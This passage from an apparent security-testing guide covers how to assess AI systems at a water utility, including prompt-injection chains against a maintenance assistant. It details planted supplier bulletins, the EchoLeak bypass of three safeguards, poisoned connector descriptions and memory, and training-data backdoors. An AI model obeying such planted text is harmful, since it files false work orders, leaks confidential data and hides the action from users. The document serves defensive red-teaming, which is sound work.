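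They tried two black-box methods. In the first, the attacker trains a substitute model on historical data, works out the most damaging temperatures for the substitute and sends them to the real model. This works because attacks on one model often succeed against another that does the same task. In the second, the attacker queries the real model, raising and lowering one temperature slightly to see which way the forecast moves. After doing this for every temperature, the attacker shifts each one a small step in its harmful direction and repeats the process until the changes reach the limit.

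On clean data, the models' average error was between 1.5% and 1.7%. The attacks raised it to between 9.0% and 13.1%, and the query method increased error more than the substitute method on all three models. Changing the temperature by 1°F shifted one model's forecast by more than 500 megawatts in some hours, when demand was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts.

Chen and colleagues then used the false forecasts to schedule seven simulated generators over ten weeks. When the attacker pushed the forecasts down, too few generators were ready, and the system had to cut off some customers on 27% of days with the substitute method and 31% with queries. Forecasts that were too high mostly raised costs.

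These consequences are probably close to a worst case. The simulation had no staff to question an odd forecast, and the substitute model was trained on the same data as its target. An electricity system also must match supply and demand continuously, whereas Eastmere's reservoirs give its staff hours to react. But the same attack would apply to Eastmere, because its forecaster also relies on temperatures that Eastmere does not measure.

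A weather forecast can be wrong by 2°C without any attacker, so the testers should run the forecaster with random temperature errors of up to 2°C and then with the most damaging errors of the same size. If both do similar harm, the forecaster is too sensitive to its weather inputs, and Eastmere has a reliability problem even if nobody attacks it. If only the chosen errors do harm, the weakness is specific to attacks.

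Both methods find damaging inputs but cannot prove that no worse ones exist. For forecasters that are neural networks made of piecewise linear parts, *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) used mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method, to find the most damaging attack within a given budget. This calculation may be practical for a small model like Eastmere's, and it would give an assessor an upper limit on the damage from attacks within that budget.

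### Defences to include in the test

The 2023 paper's countermeasure was adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model the correct answers to them. NIST counts this among the three most promising defences against evasion, but warns that it takes computing time and usually reduces accuracy on clean data. The method suits a forecaster because Eastmere knows the true demand for every past hour. Erba and colleagues argue that it does not suit their detectors, which are trained only on normal operation, without examples of attacks.

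The other two defences on NIST's list come with mathematical guarantees. Randomised smoothing bases a model's answer on many noisy copies of the input, which guarantees that the answer will stay the same if the total change to the input is small enough. This is more useful against an attacker who slightly alters an image than against one who changes four sensors by a large amount. Formal verification proves properties of a network directly, but it becomes computationally demanding as networks grow and only handles certain types of calculation.

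Testers should attack the model with its defences switched on and adapt the attack to them. NIST cites a team that broke 13 published defences this way, and says that researchers have often tested defences against weak attackers, only for stronger ones to defeat them later. Some of the best protection for Eastmere is outside the models. Authenticating sensor signals would stop an intruder from falsifying readings on the way to the control room, although Erba and colleagues note that it adds cost to normal operation. Comparing the weather feed with a second provider's would limit how far an attacker could shift the temperatures.

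### Poisoning, backdoors and privacy

Poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases that NIST describes involved models that kept learning after release. In 2016, for example, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour.

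Industrial detectors can have the same weakness. Operators often retrain them on recent plant data because equipment wears and its normal readings drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while operators collect this data, so that the detector learns to accept them and later misses the real attack. NIST (2026) assumes similar updating in the predictive maintenance example of its draft overlay, which adapts its control catalogue to predictive AI. Eastmere therefore needs to know whether the supplier retrains the detector on data from Eastmere's plant.

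Crude poisoning is usually easy to spot because it lowers the model's overall accuracy, but targeted poisoning is harder to find. If someone altered the records so that the forecaster underestimated demand only on hot weekends, its average accuracy over the year would hardly change. Operators can check for this by keeping a protected set of past readings that includes hot weekends and known faults, and running the old and new models on it before each update. This would not catch every attack, but it takes little work and also finds ordinary training errors.

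A backdoor could escape that check because the tester does not know the trigger. Methods for finding triggers exist, but most were designed for image classifiers and assume that the trigger has a fixed form. NIST calls protection against models poisoned in the supply chain a critical open problem, and a baseline cannot reasonably require a utility of Eastmere's size to solve it. Eastmere can verify that each update comes from the supplier and was not altered in transit, but this does not help if the attacker is inside the supplier.

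Attackers often extract a model to prepare for another attack, since having a copy makes evasion easier to plan. Testing for extraction adds little if the evasion testers already have full knowledge of the model. The experiments on water and electricity suggest that keeping a model secret is weak protection, because attackers did well with substitute models trained on ordinary operating data.

Attacks that infer training data matter most when the data describe people. NIST gives the example of a study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that someone took part reveals their diagnosis. A hospital should test for this before it gives outsiders access to a diagnostic model. At Eastmere, the test would add little, because an intruder who can query the forecaster can probably read the flow records as well. It would be more useful if Eastmere trained the forecaster on individual households'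 meter readings and let outsiders query it.

### A ranking for Eastmere

This ranking is based on how easily an attacker could carry out each attack and how much harm it could do. It is a judgement about one utility, because there are no reliable figures for how often such attacks happen.

| Rank | Attack | Feasibility | Consequence | Minimum baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiding a fault or intrusion from the detector | Medium: needs control of some sensor readings | High | Test |
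| 2 | Shifting the demand forecast through the weather feed | Medium to high: needs no access to Eastmere's network | Medium | Test |
| 3 | Causing false alarms | Medium: a few contradictory readings may be enough | Medium | Test |
| 4 | Poisoning either model through retraining | Low to medium: needs lasting access to data | Medium to high | Compare old and new models |
| 5 | Planting a backdoor in the detector | Low: needs a breach at the supplier | High | Verify updates, no test |
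| 6 | Extracting either model | Medium | Low by itself | Leave out |
| 7 | Inferring training data | Low to medium | Low | Leave out |

The order of the top two attacks is debatable. Attackers can reach the weather feed more easily, but a bad forecast shows on the reservoir gauges hours before customers lose water. Concealment usually requires an intruder in the operational network, which is when Eastmere most needs the detector to work. A utility with little storage might reasonably put the forecast first.

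For concealment, the minimum test should cover an attacker who controls the sensors of one controller, using both replay and white-box search. The one-controller results show that the WADI detector could have passed a test that used only replay. Simple methods still belong in the test because real attackers use them. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which attackers cropped, masked and blurred images instead of using mathematical optimisation. If the supplier won't provide a copy of the detector for white-box search, the testers can use the black-box autoencoder, but they should report that a better-informed attacker might do more damage.

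The false-alarm test can use the same equipment. Testers replay readings from a few sensors while the plant is running normally and count the alarms. For the forecasting model, they apply the random and chosen temperature errors. They also cut off the weather feed to see whether the model warns staff or keeps using old data without warning them.

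## Which attacks on language models and AI agents should be tested?

The attacks on Eastmere's detector and forecaster change numbers, but the maintenance assistant reads text, much of it from outside the utility, and can act on it. Because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, a passage in a supplier's document can work as a command. Most of the attacks worth testing on the assistant start with such a passage and differ mainly in what the attacker gains.

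### From a service bulletin to a false work order

Suppose an attacker wants Eastmere to take a healthy pump out of service. The attacker copies a pump maker's service bulletin, keeps the genuine advice on lubrication and adds a passage written for the model. The bulletin reaches Eastmere by email, and the assistant's software files it with the manuals.

Two weeks later, a technician asks the assistant about a noisy bearing on that type of pump. The software searches the files for passages that match the question and adds them, including the hostile one, to the model's input. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. If the model follows the hostile passage, it uses the work-order tool to submit a request to isolate a pump at another station. The maintenance system records the order, and a second technician carries it out.

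In a variant of the attack, the passage contains instructions for the model to look up Eastmere's network diagrams and put the details somewhere the attacker can read them. Both variants leave traces that testers can check.

| Step | What a tester can observe |
|---|---|
| The bulletin enters the files | Whether Eastmere's checks on the sender and source let it through |
| The search selects the hostile passage | The log of passages added to the model's input |
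| The model reads the passage | The model's response: refusal, warning or compliance |
| The model calls a tool | The tool's name and the details the model filled in |
| The maintenance system accepts the order | A new record in a test copy of the maintenance database |
| Or: confidential data leave | A request to the testers' own server, carrying a marker they planted in a fake document |
| The technician gets an answer | Whether the answer mentions the order or the bulletin |

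Because the supplier hosts the model, Eastmere needs the supplier's cooperation to get logs of the second, third and fourth steps. Without those logs, a test in which no false order appears is hard to interpret, because the model may have resisted the passage or the search may never have selected it. Testers can tell which happened by first putting the passage directly into the model's input and then running the whole chain.

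*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) shows why the intermediate steps matter. It covers 14,560 runs of injection attacks on DeepSeek Harness, which runs a language model as an agent. The agent explicitly refused in 68.4% of runs. In another 21.6%, the hostile text reached the model, but the attack did not meet the criteria for full or partial success. These runs are less reassuring than the refusals, because nothing shows that the agent recognised the attack.

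The assessment's two methods of judging runs gave similar rates of full success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but one classified 2.0% of runs as partial compliance and the other 7.3%. Eastmere can avoid most of this disagreement by defining success as a record in the maintenance database or a marker on the testers' server.

The last step in the table determines how long an attack goes unnoticed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that users tend to see only an agent's final answer. In one of its scenarios, an agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read and gives the user a normal-looking summary of the inbox. At Eastmere, the technician could get good advice about the bearing and never learn that the assistant had also opened an order for another pump.

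### EchoLeak: a leak from a deployed product

Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated the leak variant on a widely used product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a user's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack as a four-step chain that began with a single email and got past three safeguards:

1. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injections. The researchers worded the email as an ordinary request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
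2. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. It followed the hidden instructions and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. A filter removed external links, but missed a less common way of writing them.
3. The address pointed to an image, which the user's program tried to load automatically. This removed the need for a click.
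4. The program blocked images from unapproved sites. A Microsoft Teams service was on the approved list, however, and it fetched the attacker's address with the confidential details in it.

The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email. An outsider could therefore get information Copilot had access to, while the user saw at most a broken image.

Aim Security built the EchoLeak attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

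The vulnerability's public record would have been little help to an operator. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists it as command injection and gives no version number for a scanner to match. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

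The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. A crafted email could make the agent search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's web address. The agent sent the data from its own servers, so the request might not appear in the logs of the user's browser or company. Eastmere's assistant also runs in the cloud, so the testers need their own server to receive any leaked marker.

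Testing only Copilot's classifier would have missed the weaknesses in the link filter and the list of approved sites. Testers should therefore try to bypass every safeguard, switching off any they can't get past so that they can test the next one.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation. At Eastmere, the attacker could be a contractor who asks the assistant for the diagrams of a site they don't work at, or someone using a stolen account.

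*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest body of evidence, which comes from a public competition in March and April 2025. The security firm Gray Swan ran it with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 language models, in 44 simulated scenarios with tools such as medical records and online shops. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 made an agent break its rules. Each model committed every type of violation it was tested for at least once.

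Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The gap was wider for prohibited actions, at 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. These rates partly reflect what participants chose to attack, so they do not predict how often an attack on Eastmere would work. They do support prioritizing supplier documents over the chat window when testing the assistant. For a public chatbot, direct injection would deserve more attention because anyone could try it as often as they liked.

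Many attacks transferred between models. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. Zou and colleagues warn that different AI systems could therefore fail together. One doctored bulletin from a widely used pump maker could then affect many utilities at once, even if their assistants came from different suppliers.

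Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer between models in more detail in a second Gray Swan competition, devoted to indirect injection. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Of these, 44 had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and their success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%. None of the replayed attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with minor changes, succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

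Testers can therefore start with attacks that worked on other models, but attacks that worked only on weak models are a poor test. If a supplier reports that its assistant resisted a thousand of them, that is very little evidence that the assistant is secure.

A count of successful attacks can also mislead when the attacks resemble one another. In an experiment reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), researchers used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 and the other 4,282, but the model trained on the larger set did worse against new attacks. At its worst, it failed in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers think that the tools kept rewording a few tricks. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared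 in three of four set-ups. Eastmere should ask for results by technique, such as false claims of authority or imitations of the model's own reasoning.

### What has improved in 2026

The best models have become much harder to attack. In a late 2025 competition on indirect injection, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

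By July 2026, newer models did better still. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported results for Claude Opus 5 on 1,130 attacks chosen from a later round of the competition because they transferred well. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor Opus 4.8, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4% and 43.9% against two other versions of GPT-5.6. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Because the benchmarks differ, the figures show the direction of change better than its size.

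Anthropic also used attackers who adapt their attacks to the model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All results are for models that reason before they answer.

| Setting | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
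| Web browsing | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

An average success rate per attempt can understate the risk from a persistent attacker. In the coding tests, only about one attempt in 180 succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, but an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in a third of the scenarios. In the web browsing tests with safeguards, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. Even if these attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2%.

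The developer reported these figures about its own product. The attacking tool in the coding test was trained on earlier models, so one trained directly on Opus 5 might do better. Gray Swan now repeats its competition regularly (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), which should provide more independent comparisons.

Operators cannot assume that a newer or larger model is safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers several model families, injections succeeded in 19.6% of attack runs on average. They succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Similarly, in Anthropic's own browsing test, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5 without safeguards.

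The gap is largest for small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in the documents from which a language model writes compliance paperwork, a task close to what Eastmere's assistant does. Attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three small open models, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. A utility that runs a small open model in-house to keep its documents private may therefore be much more vulnerable to injection.

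### Corrupted documents and memory

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* also found large differences between types of attack. Attempts to override GPT-4o's instructions worked 30% of the time, while attempts at falsification worked every time. Four types of attack worked against Sonnet 5 only 0% to 5% of the time, but the average success rate was 10.7%, so other attacks must have worked far more often. The study used synthetic documents, but its results suggest that testing only attempts to override instructions would make the assistant look safer than it is.

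An attacker may be able to mislead an AI assistant with false information, without giving it any instructions. For example, a bulletin could state the wrong calibration value for a chlorine sensor. A filter that looks for commands would not detect it, and the assistant would be working normally if it repeated the value to a technician. To test for this, testers plant a bulletin that contradicts the manufacturer's manual and ask a question that both documents answer. The assistant passes if it reports the conflict or names its source clearly enough for the technician to check.

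Some assistants store notes from one conversation for use in later ones, so a hostile passage saved from a document can keep working after staff delete the document. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) includes poisoned memory among four attacks that research teams carried out on agents within ten days in July 2026. Testers can check for it by letting the assistant read a hostile document, removing the document, and then asking a related question in a new conversation from another account. They should also time how long Eastmere takes to find and delete everything the assistant saved from the document.

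### Permissions and connectors

An attacker can use an injection to exploit every permission the assistant has. The tester therefore lists what the assistant's account can do in the maintenance system and tries each action directly. If the account can close orders as well as open them, an attacker could cancel a real repair, which might do more harm than a false order. Staff may have extended the account's permissions since the last test. National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) lists such scope creep, along with privilege compromise and identity spoofing, among the risks in guidance from the United States and four allies.

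The assistant can also give users access they shouldn't have. If it reads documents through its own account, the contractor from the earlier example might get the network diagrams just by asking. To test for this, the tester logs in with the lowest level of access and asks for documents that only engineers may open. This is an ordinary access check, and it has a yes-or-no answer if the software enforces access limits outside the model.

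Connectors are the programs that link an agent to its tools. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which each connector gives the model a written description of what its tools do. That description can also contain instructions to the model. The SmarterArticles blog post *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs, in which a connector that supposedly supplied a random fact each day ran alongside one for WhatsApp. The daily-fact connector later changed its description, without needing the user's approval, so that the agent sent the user's message history to an attacker's phone number.

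Ox Security, which sells software security products, examined more than 540,000 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 22% of the MCP servers the firm flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and that 82% were malicious in the first version Ox saw. If that is typical, an alert for changed descriptions would miss most bad connectors, so Eastmere also needs to check who wrote a connector before approving it.

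Eastmere can test its response to a compromised connector without building a realistic attack. In the test environment, it changes an approved connector's description to different but harmless text. The software should then block the connector or ask for new approval. Eastmere can also check whether a connector for one purpose, such as ordering spare parts, can access data meant for another.

### Exhausting capacity or budget

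An attacker may simply want to make the assistant less useful. A document could lead the assistant to reread long manuals repeatedly, which raises the bill if the supplier charges by the amount of text processed. A document could also make it open hundreds of plausible work orders overnight, burying the genuine ones. The second attack is worse for a water utility, because technicians' time is harder to replace than computing time.

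Attacks with another goal can also stop an agent from completing its users' tasks, even when they fail. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the models least often compromised, at 8.4% of attack runs, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. Defences can add to this loss. Help Net Security reports that PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document that it flags. Under one attack, the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks. A test should therefore record whether the technician got a useful answer as well as whether the attacker succeeded.

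Eastmere can largely protect against exhaustion attacks with fixed limits on tool calls per question, spending per day and work orders per hour. For each limit, the tester sends a request that would exceed it and checks that the software stops the request and alerts someone.

### Poisoned training data

Attackers could also corrupt the language model before Eastmere's supplier uses it. Developers train these models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model.

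In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack did not work. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

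The implanted behaviour was simply to produce gibberish, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it during training. At worst, a bulletin with the trigger phrase would make Eastmere's assistant produce nonsense, which a technician would notice immediately. The researchers also made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened this backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors from early training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they did not test backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions. The study therefore does not show that 250 web pages could make an assistant isolate pumps.

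The result is more relevant to fine-tuning, in which a supplier trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of text. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. If Eastmere's supplier fine-tunes the assistant on past work orders, a large archive offers little protection. The assistant writes some of those orders, so an injection could plant poisoned examples for the next round of training.

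As with the detector, testers are unlikely to find such a backdoor. A minimum baseline should instead require the supplier to say whether it fine-tunes on customer data, who can add to that data and who reviews it.

### A ranking for the assistant

The first ranking below is for the assistant with its current permission to open work orders. The second assumes that the assistant may only draft orders, and that the maintenance system rejects any order without an engineer's approval. Like the ranking for the other two models, both are based on the likely harm and how easily an attacker could act.

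| Attack | Rank if it opens orders | Rank if it only drafts | Minimum baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| False work order through a supplier's document | 1 | 3 | Test |
| Data leak through a supplier's document | 2 | 1 | Test |
| Corrupted documents or memory | 3 | 2 | Test |
| Misuse of other permissions, such as closing orders | 4 | 7 | Check each permission |
| Compromised connector | 5 | 4 | Check the source and the response to changes |
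| Direct injection by a user | 6 | 5 | Test with a low-access account |
| Exhausting capacity or budget | 7 | 6 | Check the limits |
| Backdoor in the language model | 8 | 8 | Ask the supplier, no test |

The data leak moves to the top of the second ranking because the restriction on work orders does not affect what the assistant can read or send. Corrupted documents remain a serious threat, since a technician may act on a wrong answer without any work order. Misuse of other permissions falls furthest because, once the account has lost those permissions, one check per action confirms that they are gone.

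The false work order falls only to third because an engineer may approve it. A draft that cites a real bulletin and a real pump will look convincing, and an engineer with 40 drafts to review may read few of them closely. The test for this version should therefore include the engineers. With management's agreement, the testers place a few false drafts among the genuine ones in the approval queue, count how many the engineers approve, and cancel the approved ones before anyone acts on them.

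Eastmere could also lower the leak's rank by blocking the assistant from contacting outside addresses and stopping the technicians' screens from loading images or links in its answers. The testers would then repeat the leak test with the planted marker. EchoLeak sent data out through an approved Microsoft service, so they should try to send the marker to every address still on the approved list.

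## How is an attack test run, and when does a system pass?

Once Eastmere has chosen which attacks to test, it should settle the procedure and the definition of a pass before the first attempt, because a bad result makes it tempting to relax the definition. The testers state the harm, describe the attacker, choose an environment, attack the model alone and then the whole system, and score the outcomes. After Eastmere fixes what failed, they test again.

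### The harm and the attacker

A good goal for a test is one that people can observe directly, unlike "the assistant resists prompt injection". One such goal is that no technician receives an order to isolate a pump unless an engineer has approved it. Another is Eastmere's ten-minute limit for the detector's alarm. Managers can judge such goals without knowing how the models work.

The testers then write down what the attacker can change. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes such limits for an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. That attacker could alter a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, and automatic checks rejected any attack that broke the rules. Without such checks, an automated attacker may succeed by changing something no outsider could reach. At Eastmere, the attacker could add one supplier document but not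 edit the supplier's standing instructions to the model.

The result also depends on what the attacker knows. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran an automated attack against MELON, a defence that relies partly on a hidden check. On one model, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% with the published paper and code. Eastmere should therefore give its testers the design documents, since attackers may get them too.

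The last limit is effort. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI agents attack Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios. The agents succeeded in 13 scenarios with up to 150 attempts at each, and in 34 with up to 320. A success rate means little unless the test report also gives the number of attempts.

### From simulation to the plant

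CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to test AI for operational technology (OT) in stages. Early tests can use a crude simulation, which is quick to change and run again. Later tests use more realistic systems outside production, with hardware in the loop, meaning that real equipment is connected to a simulated process. For example, a real pump controller receives simulated pressures, and its commands change the simulated pump. The agencies advise operators to test in production only after sufficient testing of this kind.

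| Stage | Anomaly detector | Maintenance assistant | What the stage can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude simulation | A copy of the detector reads recorded data on an ordinary computer | The model reads invented bulletins and calls imitation tools | Which attacks work at all, over thousands of trials |
| Realistic system outside production | The control-room software and a spare controller run a simulated pump | The supplier's full product works with a copy of the maintenance system | Whether the attacks survive real timing, protocols and safeguards |
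| Limited production test | Staff check the alarm path on a pump that is already out of service | Testers submit an unapproved order for a pump that does not exist | Whether the live settings match the tested ones |

An attack can work at the first stage and fail at the second. For example, taking three seconds to compute a false vibration reading doesn't matter when the test uses a recording, but the real controller may need a new reading every second. An attack can also fail at the first stage and work at the second, because the real system has connections that the simulation left out.

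The second stage is expensive for a utility of Eastmere's size. The two agencies say that virtual controllers can speed up testing when the physical effects don't need modelling, and most tests on the assistant don't need this modelling. They also suggest that operators ask suppliers how the product was tested and whether the tests depended on particular operating systems or protocols. The detector's supplier could run one realistic test rig for all its customers, and Eastmere would then test only its own settings.

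On the live system, the testers should not falsify any reading that controls equipment or chlorine dosing. They should test one station at a time, have staff ready to take over by hand, and write down beforehand what would make them stop. The agencies also want AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations. Eastmere can check this safely by switching the detector off for an hour and seeing whether staff notice and follow the manual procedure.

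In 2026, AI agents in misconfigured evaluations reached the systems of outside organisations. A test network should therefore block every outside connection except to a short list of destinations, such as the server that receives planted markers. Testers should confirm from inside the network that the block works, and use passwords that work nowhere else. One person should be able to cut the connection at any time. If the attacking tool is an AI agent, it needs the same isolation as its target. Real data should also stay out of the test network, as CISA and ASD's ACSC advise.

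### The model alone, then the whole system

The testers first attack the model with the surrounding safeguards switched off, as Kurakin and colleagues did with the Gemini models. Wallace and colleagues point out that this makes success rates higher than real attackers would achieve. Eastmere can still use the result to see how heavily the utility depends on its other safeguards.

The testers then switch the safeguards back on and adapt their attacks to them. They can't skip this step by multiplying the separate failure rates. Suppose the assistant follows 4% of hostile passages and a filter misses 10% of them. The combined rate would be 0.4% if the two failures were unrelated, but a passage that reads like ordinary maintenance advice may get past both. If the filter misses every passage the assistant follows, the combined rate is still 4%. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still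 worked against several filters at once.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. It can be low even when attackers break many scenarios. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, although only 0.5% of their attempts succeeded. Eastmere therefore also needs the share of scenarios broken.

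The rate also depends on who makes the attempts. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which people attacked models with and without defences. For one model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects which people took part and how they attacked.

A test with no successes does not show that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the p that makes this chance 5%:

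(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If none of 300 attack attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate, p, is about 1%. A system with a true rate of 1% or more would get through 300 attempts without a successful attack at most 5% of the time. When no attempt succeeds, p is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

Whether a 1% attack success rate is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

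| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Lowering the bound by another factor of ten takes ten times as many trials. One successful attack in 300 trials raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%, and the testers would need roughly 470 trials in total, with no further successes, to bring it back to 1%. Running that many trials is practical in a simulation but rarely on a test rig with real equipment.

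### Why clean trials can mislead

These calculations assume that trials are independent, which is rarely true in attack tests. Suppose Eastmere's testers write 30 hostile bulletins and run each ten times. If the assistant always reacts the same way to a given bulletin, they have 30 independent results instead of 300, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%.

Real models are somewhere in between. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. That is far above the average success rate of attacks on these models in the contest, so a few good attacks account for much of the risk. Skill is also unevenly distributed among attackers: in four of the study's five groups of widely reusable attacks, a single participant wrote every attack, and it was a different participant each time.

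Attackers also learn from their failures. Wallace and colleagues compared independent attempts with a sequence in which the attacker saw each response before trying again. The sequence succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts, and the gap grew as the number increased.

An attacker can also practise elsewhere and use only the best attempt. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-Red a simulation of the AI-run vending machine in their office. GPT-Red tried many messages on the simulation, then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cancelling another customer's order. Someone who buys the same maintenance assistant as Eastmere could practise in the same way, and Eastmere's logs would then contain one successful attack and none of the failures before it.

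The statistical bound covers only attacks like the ones in the test, so it can be far off for a stronger attacker. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, neither Gemini 3.6 Flash nor Gemini 3.7 Flash, used as the attacker, broke Gemini 4 Argon in any of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. Treating the scenarios as independent trials gives an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate. But Gemini 4 Argon itself, a stronger attacker, succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios with the same number of attempts.

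### Fixed against adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is a text that someone wrote before the test and uses unchanged against every system. An adaptive attacker changes the attack to suit the defence. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, compared the two on 12 published defences of four kinds:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt to make the intended task or the rules clearer to the model.
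- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector as a filter.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

Some of these defences target prompt injection and others jailbreaks. For each one, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. The methods were mathematical optimisation using the model's internals, an attacking model trained by trial and error, an automated search, and human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, for example, rose from 2% to 96%.

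The clearest comparison uses 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks for agents. The fixed attack was a standard template, while the automated search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attack succeeded, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with the defence in place.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
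|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
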